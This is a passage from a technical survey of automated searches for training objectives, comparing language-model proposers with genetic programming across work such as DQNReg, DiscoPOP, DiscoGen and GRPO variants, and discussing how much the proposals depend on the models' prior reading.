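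Each of these numbers is the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by 0.87. With rewards of 0 and 1, this factor is the same however many of the eight answers are right. The pairwise comparison is therefore equivalent to subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a published variant, already did this, as *Entropy-Gradient Inversion* (2026) describes, so the search rediscovered this part of the formula in a more complicated form. The algorithm also changes the clipping range depending on the sign of the advantage, and it randomly ignores some of the tokens with the most influence on an update to keep the model from relying too much on particular words.

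The other algorithm sets a budget for each token. The more extreme a token's advantage, the less its probability can change before the objective stops rewarding the change. With a budget of 4, a token with an advantage of 2 can double in probability, and one with an advantage of 1 can quadruple.

### A test on untouched problems

*Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included the held-out test that POISE lacked. The Meta team used GPT-5.5 to rewrite the GRPO loss and the rules for selecting which groups of answers to train on. They compared five independent searches with five that shared their results. Each search made 100 proposals and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model for 15 steps with each one.

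Sharing results between searches appeared to help. The best candidate from the shared searches improved on GRPO by 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the independent ones. But these candidates solved 15 and 14 of 408 problems, and GRPO solved about 11. Differences of a few problems give a search little useful feedback for choosing between objectives.

The next stage trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 50 steps and tested it on 423 other coding problems. One shared-search candidate beat GRPO by 6.6 per cent on those problems. It gives more weight to correct answers that resemble what the reference model would write and to wrong answers that don't.

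Finally, Peng and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model three times with each of seven candidates and with unmodified GRPO, then tested the results on 632 coding problems not used in the search. The models trained with GRPO solved 23.26 per cent of the problems on average, compared with 23.10 per cent for the best discovered objective and between 21.0 and 22.9 per cent for the other six. GRPO and the best candidate are effectively tied, since the difference between them is one problem. None of the seven did better than GRPO, the algorithm the search had started from, even though the model, training data and number of steps were the same as in the previous stage.

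The same system found video recommendation designs that carried over to new datasets, so the search method has some value. It received much weaker feedback on GRPO, and 50 training steps may be too few to reveal the benefit of a better objective. Even so, the gains on GRPO did not last, and this is the most direct evidence available on whether such gains do.

### Fewer parts instead of more

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let three language models propose any change to a GRPO training program, from new formulas to different constants. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model also used in POISE, with a fixed time limit and measured its highest accuracy on MATH validation problems during training. GRPO scored 48.0 per cent. The best result was a simplification that Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed in the second round after the initial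 one. It scored 69.4 per cent, slightly above the 68.8 per cent of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment.

Claude's winning program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and makes the answer more or less likely in proportion to the difference. It removes the clip and the probability ratio, and uses tuned constants. More inventive formulas did less well. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus proposed splitting the probability ratio into a running average and a remainder and limiting only the remainder. This program reached 61.6 per cent. For all three models, ideas that changed the algorithm scored, on average, below the starting program's 48.0 per cent.

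Much of the 21-point gain probably reflects a poor starting point. In Xia and colleagues' setup, GRPO brought the same model to 72.4 per cent on MATH-500, higher than the winner's score here, though the training time and test problems differed. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their winners work on other data or larger models. They also tried training Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, using reinforcement learning on the ideas' scores. Its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas did not, because it increasingly repeated a few simple proposals that were easy to implement.

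Removing the clip can be harmless because the clip does nothing when training uses each batch for only one update. The ratio q compares the current policy with the one that generated the answers. These are identical when that single update is computed, so q is exactly 1. The slope of q · A is then the same as the slope of A · log π, the formula without a ratio. The clip matters only when training reuses a batch for several updates, as PPO usually does.

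Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, tested this without any search. They removed parts of GRPO by hand and trained three small models on 1,800 school-level maths problems with each version. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five English maths tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
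| None | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| No ratio or clip | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| Positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Raw rewards, no group comparison | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama, but its five scores average 17.2.)

The version without the ratio and clip is at least as good as GRPO for all three models, but its lead is a point or less, too small to show that it is better. On two Chinese tests, it beat GRPO with both Qwen models but lost with Llama. Comparing rewards within the group seems to matter more than the ratio and clip. Without that comparison, wrong answers get a reward of zero or slightly more, so training doesn't push the model away from them, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen ended up worse than before training. Ignoring negative advantages had a similar effect on the smallest model.

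Group comparison may be less useful for longer tasks. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method, for training models that search for information before answering. REINFORCE was the most stable and needed the least reasoning. The paper attributes this to the wide variation among attempts at a long task, which makes the group average a noisy baseline.

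## Language models and genetic programming as ways to vary loss code

Researchers ran automated searches for loss functions long before language models could write code. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) cites an example from 1994 and reports a large new search. These searches used genetic programming, which makes random edits to programs and keeps the ones that score well. Their outer loop is the same as DiscoPOP's except for the variation operator, which makes new candidates from old ones.

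### Random edits to a loss

Genetic programming treats a formula as a tree of operations. For the DPO loss, log(1 + exp(−βρ)), the tree is

log( add( 1, exp( neg( multiply( β, ρ ) ) ) ) )

The logarithm is at the top of the tree. The addition below it has two branches, the constant 1 and the exponential with everything under it. A mutation replaces one part of the tree at random. The table shows five possible mutations, chosen for illustration rather than sampled at random, with x standing for βρ.

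| Mutation | New loss | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| log becomes square | (1 + exp(−x))² | Still favours the chosen answer, with eight times the slope at the start |
| exp becomes square | log(1 + x²) | Slope is zero at ρ = 0, so the policy never moves |
| ρ becomes 1 | log(1 + exp(−β)) | Constant, so there is no gradient |
| neg becomes exp | log(1 + exp(exp(x))) | Favours the rejected answer |
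| exp becomes log | log(1 + log(−x)) | Undefined at ρ = 0, so the first batch fails |

Only the last of these produces an error. The three in the middle run normally and waste a training run.

Crossover swaps branches between two trees. Take the DPO loss and the squared loss, (x − 1)², as parents. If the whole squared loss replaces x in the DPO formula, the result is

log(1 + exp(−(x − 1)²))

This curve peaks at x = 1 and falls away on both sides. Training starts at x = 0, to the left of the peak, so gradient descent pushes x further down and teaches the policy to favour rejected answers, although both parents do the opposite. If the squared loss replaces the constant 1 instead, the result is

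log((x − 1)² + exp(−x))

That loss is reasonable. It falls from 0.693 at x = 0 to a minimum near x = 1.16 and then rises, so it pulls an overconfident policy back, as the squared loss does. The same operation on the same parents gives a harmful loss or a sensible one depending on where it cuts, and the operator uses no information about which cut is better.

### Twenty thousand programs

Co-Reyes and colleagues used mutation without crossover to search for value losses like the one in the Atari work. They wrote each loss as a graph, in which one result can feed several later operations. A graph could have up to 20 operations of 26 kinds, including addition, maximum, logarithm and calls to a neural network. Every input and output had a type, such as state, action or number, and mutations could connect only matching types. This restriction ruled out many invalid programs in advance, but the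 search could still produce useless ones.

The search kept a population of 300 losses. At each step it drew 25 at random and added a mutated copy of the best one to the population. It also removed the oldest member, whatever its score, so that one lucky result could not keep a program in the population indefinitely.

Three checks saved training time. The first rejected any program whose output was not a single number or did not depend on the network's parameters. The second ran each new program on ten random inputs and, if its outputs matched those of an earlier program, reused the earlier score. The third used the program as the loss to train an agent on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and rejected the program if the agent did badly. About 70 per cent of proposals were duplicates, and the CartPole test eliminated about 40 per cent of the rest, so roughly 18 per cent went on to the full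 set of tasks. One search evaluated about 20,000 programs in 72 hours on 300 CPUs.

With CartPole and LunarLander as the training tasks, the search started from random programs and rediscovered the temporal-difference loss. With CartPole alone, it found the same loss without the discount factor γ, which that task evidently did not require. In a comparison on five tasks, starting from the known loss instead of random programs raised the final training score by 40 per cent.

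The searches that began with the known loss also produced two new ones. Write Y for the target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and δ for the error, Q(s, a) − Y. The simpler loss, DQNReg, is

δ² + 0.1 · Q(s, a)

Co-Reyes and colleagues describe the added term as a regularizer that keeps value estimates low, which counters the tendency of deep Q-learning (DQN) to overestimate. Training with DQNReg is also identical to subtracting 0.05 from every reward and training with the ordinary loss. The target Y stays fixed during an update, so the slope with respect to Q is 2(Q − Y) + 0.1, or 2(Q − (Y − 0.05)), which is the slope of the ordinary loss with a target 0.05 lower. Because the target contains the reward, lowering the reward by 0.05 has the same effect. In a gridworld that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before, this amounts to a small penalty for each step, which engineers often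 add by hand. It would also explain why the estimates under DQNReg settled well below the true values, since a penalty of 0.05 per step adds up to as much as 5 when γ is 0.99.

The other loss, DQNClipped, is

max( Q, δ² + Y ) + max( δ, γ · (max Q(s′, a′))² )

When the estimate exceeds the target by less than 1, Q is larger than δ² + Y, so the first part of the loss has a slope of 1 no matter how small the excess is. At an excess of 0.1, the squared loss has a slope of 0.2, so DQNClipped pushes the estimate down at least five times as hard. Later in training, the ordinary update applied about 95 per cent of the time.

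DQNReg matched or beat DQN and an improved version of DQN on almost all the control and gridworld tasks, including tasks not used in the search. It also beat both of them and PPO on four Atari games. On Road Runner it scored 65,516, compared with 39,544 for DQN. The search used no image-based tasks, so the Atari games were a harder test of transfer than most losses written by language models have passed. However, the test covered only four games, and the researchers took the baseline scores from earlier papers.

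DQNReg came first in the published ranking of programs, with a score of 3.907. The programs ranked third, fourth and fifth were the same loss with added terms, such as −γ, that have no effect on the gradient. The duplicate check missed them because it compared outputs instead of gradients. The program ranked 11,146th still scored 3.846, so thousands of candidates scored nearly as high as DQNReg. When the researchers repeated the search ten times, four runs reached the top score and two of those found DQNReg.

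### From random edits to language models

Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, replaced random mutation with a language model trained on changes programmers had made to public code. People usually edit code for a reason, so a model that imitates their edits should produce more useful changes than random mutation. In one test, the researchers planted bugs in a short program and measured how often a single edit repaired it. As the number of bugs rose, the success rate fell far more slowly for the language model than for random mutation. They then used the model to evolve Python programs that design simulated walking robots.

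FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described in 2024, used a general code model without special training. It gave the model two earlier programs, ordered by score, and prompted it to write a better one. People wrote the surrounding program, and FunSearch evolved one function inside it. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in 2025, extended the approach to whole files and gave the model longer instructions and more feedback.

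A language model can change several parts of a program in one edit, while Co-Reyes and colleagues' mutation operator changes one node at a time. Going from the ordinary loss to DQNReg takes two new operations, one to multiply Q by 0.1 and one to add the result to the loss, and the multiplication has no effect until another node uses it. The language model's advantage grows with the size of the program. For example, in an update rule that trains a policy to copy a planner, a change to the planner's output usually requires a matching change in the loss, and two independent random edits would almost never match.

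Code from a language model also usually runs. In the published DiscoPOP log, 14 of the 18 proposals passed the unit tests, including one with a missing minus sign. Genetic programming uses scores only to choose parents, whereas a language model can use them, along with error messages and training curves, to decide what to change. On CIFAR-10, GPT-4 got worse results when it wasn't shown the scores.

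### Mutation and crossover as prompts

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* includes the full prompts for both operators. Mutation produced 65 per cent of the new candidates. For each mutation, Sygkounas and colleagues gave the model an update rule's code, fitness, training metrics and any errors, and told it to rewrite exactly one major mechanism based on the failures it found there. Their earlier system for evolving reward functions also made small edits, but they dropped these because early update rules had structural faults that small edits couldn't repair.

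For crossover, the model received two rules with their results and had to combine the stronger mechanisms from each into one coherent rule. This is much looser than swapping branches, since the model may rewrite both mechanisms to make them fit.

Crossover achieves little if the parents are nearly identical, so the researchers also considered how different the parents were. They drew the first parent with a probability that increases with fitness. The second depended on the score

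S = α · F + (1 − α) · d

where F is the rule's fitness and d is the Levenshtein distance between the two loss functions' code. This distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, here rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose a near-copy of the first parent has a fitness of 0.65 and a distance of 0.1, and a quite different rule has 0.5 and 0.7. With α at 0.5, the near-copy scores 0.375 and the different rule 0.6, so crossover is more likely to use the different rule. With α at 1, only fitness counts and the near-copy leads.

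The main searches used α = 0.5 and reached a fitness between 0.65 and 0.69. The best fitness was about 0.50 at α = 0 and about 0.56 at α = 1. The paper contradicts itself on what these two extremes mean. In the formula, α = 1 ignores distance, but the discussion of the test describes α = 1 as "full regularization" and α = 0 as having no structural regularization. The discussion also attributes the improvement to "structural similarity", although the formula rewards difference. Choosing by fitness alone therefore beat choosing by distance alone if the code follows the formula, but did worse if the code follows the discussion.

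Either way, the middle setting did best, but the comparison used few runs. Its lead over the better extreme was 0.09 to 0.13, similar to the 0.10 difference between the two Claude searches, which had the same settings. An effect this large would also be surprising because the weight affects only the choice of second parent in crossover, which produced about a third of the candidates.

Text distance is also a crude measure of how differently two losses behave. A copy with every variable renamed looks new, and deleting a single minus sign can reverse the direction of training. Comparing the losses' outputs on the same inputs, as Co-Reyes and colleagues did, avoids both problems but is harder for an update rule that trains several networks.

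### Hundreds of candidates against thousands

Goldie and colleagues say that searches with language models generally test tens of algorithms, while searches with random edits test thousands. Their example of a random-edit search is the evolutionary search over programs that produced the optimizer Lion. A single run evaluated 30,000 candidates, even though it started from hand-designed optimizers.

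| Search | Edits by | Candidates | Looking for | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Random operators | 30,000 | Optimizer | Hand-designed optimizers |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | Random operators | about 20,000 | Value loss | Random programs or the DQN loss |
| Xu and colleagues | Language model | 300 rounds | Variant of GRPO | GRPO and ten papers |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | Language model | at least 240 | Update rule | Rules the model wrote |
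| Lu and colleagues | Language model | about 100 | Preference loss | Four published losses |
| Xia and colleagues | Language model | 63 | Variant of GRPO | GRPO |

Lion's search evaluated 300 times as many candidates as the DiscoPOP search, but this doesn't make GPT-4 300 times as efficient, because the table shows how many candidates each team tried, not how many it needed. Each team tested roughly as many as its compute budget allowed. Co-Reyes and colleagues spent about one CPU-hour per program. A candidate in the DiscoPOP search took 4 GPU-hours, so 20,000 of them would have taken 80,000 GPU-hours.

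FunSearch used a language model and still drew about a million samples. Its programs were quick to score, so there was little reason to stop early. AlphaEvolve, which used stronger models and more informative prompts, needed thousands of samples.

A search that tests fewer candidates is more efficient only if its result is as good, and these searches produced an optimizer, a value loss and a preference loss, which have no common measure of quality. DQNReg raised the training score in its own search from 2.28 to 3.907, while the best preference losses from GPT-4 were hard to distinguish from DPO. But DPO may leave less room for improvement than the DQN loss did on gridworlds.

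Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of discovering the same algorithms but left out direct evolution of formulas. Programs with different structures are hard to run in parallel on a GPU, and each evaluation in reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. They therefore assume that language models search more efficiently than random edits, and their experiments do not test this assumption. The experiments do support the narrower claim that a language model can find effective algorithms with few evaluations if it starts from a good one.

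### Comparisons at equal budget

A fair comparison gives every method the same task, starting point and budget. The simplest control for a language-model search is repeated sampling, in which the researcher runs the model many times on the same prompt and keeps the best program.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared the code-evolution method ShinkaEvolve with two simpler baselines on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The first baseline, repeated sampling, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the best, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so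 differences on individual problems may be due to luck.

They also compared the methods with AIDE, a system designed for machine learning competitions, on ten such competitions. These resemble a search for objectives more closely because the candidates are programs that train models. Repeated sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two of the ten, while the baseline that saw earlier programs matched or beat it on six. Building on earlier code seems to matter in this setting, but an elaborate way of selecting that code may not.

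*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) offers better evidence for evolution. The task was to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Every method made 64 proposals with the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers repeated each search ten times. Repeated sampling gained little after the first few draws, while evolution kept improving to the end. Some evolutionary searches started with a working program that did not count towards the 64, but evolution from scratch had no such advantage.

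The two studies are compatible. Both suggest that a model does better when it can revise earlier attempts, and Gideoni and colleagues add that the machinery for selecting among those attempts contributes less than its designers assume. Other parts of the set-up can matter more than selection. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, search had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Rewriting the problem to cover a wider class of functions lowered the bound to 0.3482 with every method, a gain about twenty times as large.

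Neither study includes genetic programming, so neither shows how much better a language model's edits are than random ones. Lehman and colleagues' repair test makes that comparison, but fixing bugs in a short, familiar program is much easier than inventing a loss. Co-Reyes and colleagues' tasks would suit a full comparison, because training each candidate takes little compute. Random mutation, repeated sampling and language-model evolution could all start from the DQN loss and get the same number of training runs. The comparison should include several searches per method and a final test on new games. A current model's training data probably includes descriptions of DQNReg, which would complicate the comparison.

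### Whether newer models choose better experiments

Most of the searches above used models that are now well behind the best, such as GPT-4 and o3-mini. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. A run could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

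The baseline for each problem was the best attempt from a group of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency was measured by how much computing a model needs to reach that score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost per run. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably ahead, but by an uncertain amount. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

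Final scores have not accelerated in the same way and still double about every 14.6 months. Newer models reach a given result with much less computing, but their best results are improving more slowly. This suggests that in a search over losses, newer models would reduce wasted training runs more than they would find much better losses. None of this measures loss design specifically. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their problems private so that models can't train on them.

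Judging an untested idea is a different skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent agreement between humans. If models judge losses no better than this, it is risky to let them discard proposals before training, as POISE does when it implements only the top-ranked one.

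### Fewer runs, narrower variety

A language model saves training runs by avoiding most edits that nobody would make on purpose, but this also limits what it tries. GPT-4 mostly made small changes to the logistic loss, and Sygkounas and colleagues got new combinations of known parts despite their bans. Training the model on its own results can narrow the range further. When Si and colleagues did this, their model began to repeat a few easy ideas. Šurina, Mansouri and colleagues had more success with this approach in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, where they trained the model during an evolutionary search and found better algorithms more efficiently on three optimization problems, including bin packing and the travelling salesman problem.

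Random edits do not guarantee variety either. Most of Co-Reyes and colleagues' proposals duplicated earlier ones, and the top-ranked losses were the same loss written in several ways. But random mutation is not biased toward formulas that look sensible, and it found DQNClipped, which few people would have written by hand. A search can test thousands of such unusual formulas if each trains in minutes, but not if each takes 4 GPU-hours. In that case a language model is the more practical choice, even without proof that its edits are better.

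Language-model searches could still use the duplicate check. A version that compared slopes instead of outputs would have caught the repeated versions of DQNReg. With a small tolerance, it would also have flagged the first candidate in the DiscoPOP log, which is practically the same as DPO, before the researchers trained a model with it.

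## How far proposals depend on what the model has read

Genetic programming starts from a list of operations, with no knowledge of published losses. A language model starts with much of the machine learning literature in its training data, which raises the suspicion that its search only appears to discover things. The argument has four steps:

1. Proposers have read the literature on training objectives.
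2. Researchers put known losses in the prompt and ask for references to earlier work.
3. The losses that come out resemble published ones.
4. Therefore, the search retrieves known losses and recombines them.

A search that only retrieves published formulas can never beat the best published loss, but one that recombines them can return formulas nobody has tried, some of which might be better.

### What GPT-4 remembered and what the prompt supplied

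Lu and colleagues use GPT-4 to propose losses, and write that their method "utilizes the extensive knowledge embedded in the LLM", which saves them from designing a search space by hand. They also cite the limits of human creativity as a reason to automate the search. These two points are in tension, since GPT-4 learned about losses from what people had written.

Three of the seven losses on the researchers' list, including DiscoPOP, use the exponential loss, which was not among the four losses in the prompt. GPT-4 also tried label smoothing and the triplet loss in the published log, and neither was among those four. All three ideas almost certainly came from GPT-4's training data. They are older than DPO, so GPT-4 could have learned them without any training data about DPO. The original GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, before any of the preference losses in the prompt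 were published.

GPT-4 could draw candidates from the literature, but it could not have remembered how well a new blend of these curves would train Gemma 7B. Those scores had to come from training runs. In the preference search, the scores were so noisy that they probably added little to what GPT-4 already knew, so the search may have depended on prior reading even more than its design implies.

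Most later searches also began with known code. The main exceptions are the search in which Sygkounas and colleagues banned the standard mechanisms, and DiscoGen, which can start an agent with an empty file.

### Resemblance without reading

A proposed loss can resemble a published one without being copied from it. Co-Reyes and colleagues started one search from random programs, with no access to the literature, and it still found the temporal-difference loss. Alfano and colleagues' evolution strategy rediscovered DPO, although they had set one of the objective's two functions to the one DPO uses. Both searches reached the known formula because it performed well on their tasks.

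Resemblance is better evidence of copying when a proposal contains a detail that the task doesn't call for. Goldie and colleagues give an example in their paper on DiscoGen. An agent that had to write a loss for language modelling produced one with these steps:

1. Subtract 0.1 from the model's raw score for the correct next token.
2. Multiply all the scores by 10.
3. Calculate the cross-entropy with label smoothing of 0.05.
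4. Add 0.01 times the entropy of the model's predictions, which rewards confident predictions.

The first two steps come from additive margin softmax, a method for face verification. Its scores are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, and multiplying them lets the model express high confidence. A language model's scores have no such limits, and the network can cancel the factor's effect on the cross-entropy by making its scores ten times smaller. The agent seems to have copied both steps, even though the multiplication only made sense in the original setting. Label smoothing and the entropy term also work against each other, since one discourages confidence and the other rewards it.

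The loss still performed close to the best in the comparison, on both the search data and unseen data. Going by the researchers' description, it combined familiar parts in an unusual way. They hand-picked it as one of two interesting algorithms that transferred well, so we can't infer from it how often agents produce such losses.

### Where no known algorithm fits

If proposals depend on the literature, they should get worse where the literature is thin. Goldie and colleagues' 2025 comparison of discovery methods provides some evidence. They wanted to replace PPO's drift function and several other parts of reinforcement learning, mostly optimizers. They used the same proposer, o3-mini, and gave it a known algorithm to start from when possible.

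| Part to replace | Information available to it | Starting point | Result with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's drift function | Probability ratio and advantage | PPO | Weak on search environments, best on unseen ones |
| Simple optimizer | Parameter, gradient and six running averages of the gradient | Plain gradient descent | Best on both |
| OPEN | The same eight quantities and four more | Plain gradient descent | Failed badly |
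| OPEN with memory | The same twelve | Adam | Very close to Adam, strong on unseen environments |
| LPG | Rewards, action probabilities and a vector with no fixed meaning | None available | Not attempted |

OPEN is an optimizer designed for the difficulties of reinforcement learning. In its original form, a small neural network decides how much to change each parameter. Four additional inputs describe how far training has progressed, how long the agent has trained on the current batch of data, how deep in the network the parameter is, and whether the neuron it feeds has become inactive. Standard optimizers don't use most of this information.

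The researchers told o3-mini the meaning, shape and range of every input. Many of its proposals still produced errors, and the researchers report that it could not use the four extra inputs correctly. It could have reached a reasonable solution by ignoring them and writing the simple optimizer that did so well in the other test.

In the version with memory, the best proposal came early in the search, and its only real use of the new information was to give each layer its own learning rate. Later proposals used more of the inputs and did much worse. The early proposal did better on unseen environments than the neural network it was compared with, mainly because it differed little from Adam.

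Goldie and colleagues suggest that o3-mini succeeded with the simple optimizer partly because its training data cover gradient-based optimization well. They also point to the optimizer's easily understood inputs and to a learning rate tuned separately for each environment. The comparison with OPEN supports the first two explanations, since both searches started from plain gradient descent. But OPEN has more inputs as well as less familiar ones, and the researchers ran each search only once. Adding four familiar inputs to the simple optimizer would help show whether the number of inputs or their unfamiliarity caused the failure with OPEN.

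LPG (learned policy gradient) is closer to an objective, since it replaces the rule for updating the policy. Most algorithms have the agent estimate a value, but LPG has it output a vector whose meaning emerges during training. The researchers knew of no practical algorithm that uses such a vector, so they had nothing to start the search from and left o3-mini out. They call this a key limitation of language-model proposals. However, they did not try starting without an algorithm, so the limitation applies to their procedure and may not apply to every language model. They did train a neural network for the same role by differentiating through the agent's learning.

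### Working code or an empty file

DiscoGen allows the starting point to vary while the task stays the same. Each task specifies an area of machine learning, the parts of the code an agent may change, the datasets for the search and the datasets for the final test. It also specifies whether the editable files contain working code or only a description of their inputs and outputs.

DiscoGen covers about 99 billion tasks, but this total is a poor guide to how many different problems there are, because a few environments can be combined in many ways. Off-policy reinforcement learning, for example, has four games. Each can belong to the search, the test or neither, which gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements, or 50 after leaving out those with no search game or no test game. Multiplying by the choices of editable parts, starting point and measure of success gives 38,100 tasks. Multi-agent reinforcement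 learning accounts for 97 billion of the total, mainly because its 17 environments can form so many combinations.

DiscoBench includes these reinforcement learning tasks in which the agent writes only a loss:

| Type of learning | Standard code | Search data | Unseen test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the agent's current policy | PPO | Breakout, Freeway | Asterix, Space Invaders |
| From stored experience | DQN | Breakout, Freeway | Asterix, Space Invaders |
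| From a fixed dataset | ReBRAC | 5 robot datasets | 5 others |
| Several agents at once | Independent PPO | 6 environments | 10 others |

The fixed-dataset area has two such tasks, one for the policy loss and one for the value loss. The games in the first two rows are simplified Atari games from the same collection, so the test there uses new games but not a new kind of environment.

An agent had up to 24 hours and 80 actions, such as editing a file or starting a training run, for each task in which it changed one part. Goldie and colleagues started most experiments from empty files. To measure the effect of the starting point, they ran DeepSeek-V3.2 from both working code and empty files in eight of the quicker areas, including the first two in the table. It produced a valid solution in 92.4 per cent of attempts from working code and 75.4 per cent from empty files. Its Elo ratings were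 1101 and 899 respectively, which means solutions based on working code would win about 76 per cent of comparisons.

These figures exaggerate how much working code helps an agent to discover something. An agent given the standard code can submit it unchanged as a valid solution, while an agent given an empty file has to write one. The ratings also penalize failed attempts, so they partly repeat the difference in success rates. The researchers looked informally at some of the solutions based on working code and found that many stayed close to the original. Working code made success more likely, but it probably also made the solutions less varied.

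An agent that starts from an empty file can still use what the model has read. If it needs a loss for the first row of the table, it can write PPO from memory. The researchers point out that agents could always have implemented the standard code, but often failed to do even this reliably. On tasks with a single editable part, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in 71.3 per cent of attempts, and it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 89.0 per cent of tasks. These models had surely read about PPO and DQN, but that was not enough for them to produce working code every time.

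### The gap on unseen datasets

The next table compares ratings on the search data and on unseen data across all of DiscoBench.

| Code written by | Search data | Unseen data | Change in deficit to standard code |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (standard code) | 1129 | 1144 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 | from 98 to 146 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 | from 181 to 216 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 | from 237 to 213 |

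Goldie and colleagues see signs of overfitting because the standard code performed better relative to the models on unseen data. Two of the three models fell further behind it, but GPT-OSS 120B caught up slightly. Stronger evidence is that the individual algorithms that did best on the search data generally transferred poorly. The two algorithms they chose to describe were good but not the best on the search data.

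Staying close to the literature may have a practical benefit. Researchers have tried PPO on many problems, so it is unlikely to depend on the details of two games. A new loss has passed only the tests used in the search that found it. The o3-mini drift functions, which stayed close to PPO, fit this pattern.

The three models tested in DiscoBench date from 2025 and were weaker than the best closed models at the time. Nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of late 2026, which would probably write valid code far more often. Future results will be harder to interpret because the tasks are now public and may enter training data. The researchers plan a private version with undisclosed datasets. This would protect the test data, but the standard algorithms would still be in the models' training data.

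### Telling memory from search

When a search returns a known objective, the proposer may have remembered it or reached it through trial and error guided by the scores, and it is often impossible to tell which from the result alone. For example, one of the algorithms in Xu and colleagues' search contains the same advantage calculation as Dr. GRPO. The proposer could have remembered this calculation, found it in the system's library of papers or reached it by experiment.

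Researchers could test this dependence by choosing objectives published after a model's training data ends and counting how often the model's search arrives at them. Running a newer model, whose training data covers those objectives, on the same task would show how much difference reading about them makes. No published search for objectives seems to include this test. It would also require keeping recent papers out of the prompt, whereas POISE and the system from Xu and colleagues deliberately supply ideas from papers.

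Another test would disguise a familiar problem. In the preference task, the prompt could describe the four log-probabilities as unnamed numbers and not mention preferences or classification. The mathematics would be the same, so a large drop in performance would mean that the model had relied on recognizing the problem. OPEN did not test this, because its inputs were unusual and the researchers explained them without disguising them.

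The simplest check is to withhold the scores. If a model proposes a loss just as often without them, the loss probably came from memory. When Lu and colleagues withheld scores on CIFAR-10, results got worse, so GPT-4's memory does not seem to explain all of the improvement there.

Banning known mechanisms is the only approach that researchers have tried at length on reinforcement learning algorithms, and it excludes only what is on the list. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* used prompts that banned the usual value estimates and policy updates. The prompts still allowed planning with a learned model of the environment, which has a large literature, and both winning rules came from that area. A longer list of bans might have pushed the language model further from known methods, or it might have left nothing that worked.

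### Removing an algorithm from a model

The most direct test is to make a model forget a method and see whether the model can reinvent it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did this with 20 classic computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. None of the 20 is a training objective, but the experiment addresses the same question.

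The experiment used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, the model was trained to answer questions about the algorithm without revealing how it works, a procedure called unlearning. The model then received a programming problem with a time limit that only an efficient method could meet. It could run code, submit solutions and read feedback on its failures. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm without hints and another 128 with each of two kinds of hint. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

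| Help given | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 6.6 | 35.2 |
| The general idea | 38.8 | 13.3 | 40.5 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 72.5 | 46.6 | 73.2 |

Before unlearning, the two stronger models could solve almost all the problems. After unlearning, and without hints, the models together recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms, and these tended to be simple. Gemma reinvented Huffman coding, a way of compressing text, in 99.2 per cent of attempts, but never found Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. With a step-by-step explanation of the method, it succeeded in 88.3 per cent of attempts, so writing the code was not the main obstacle.

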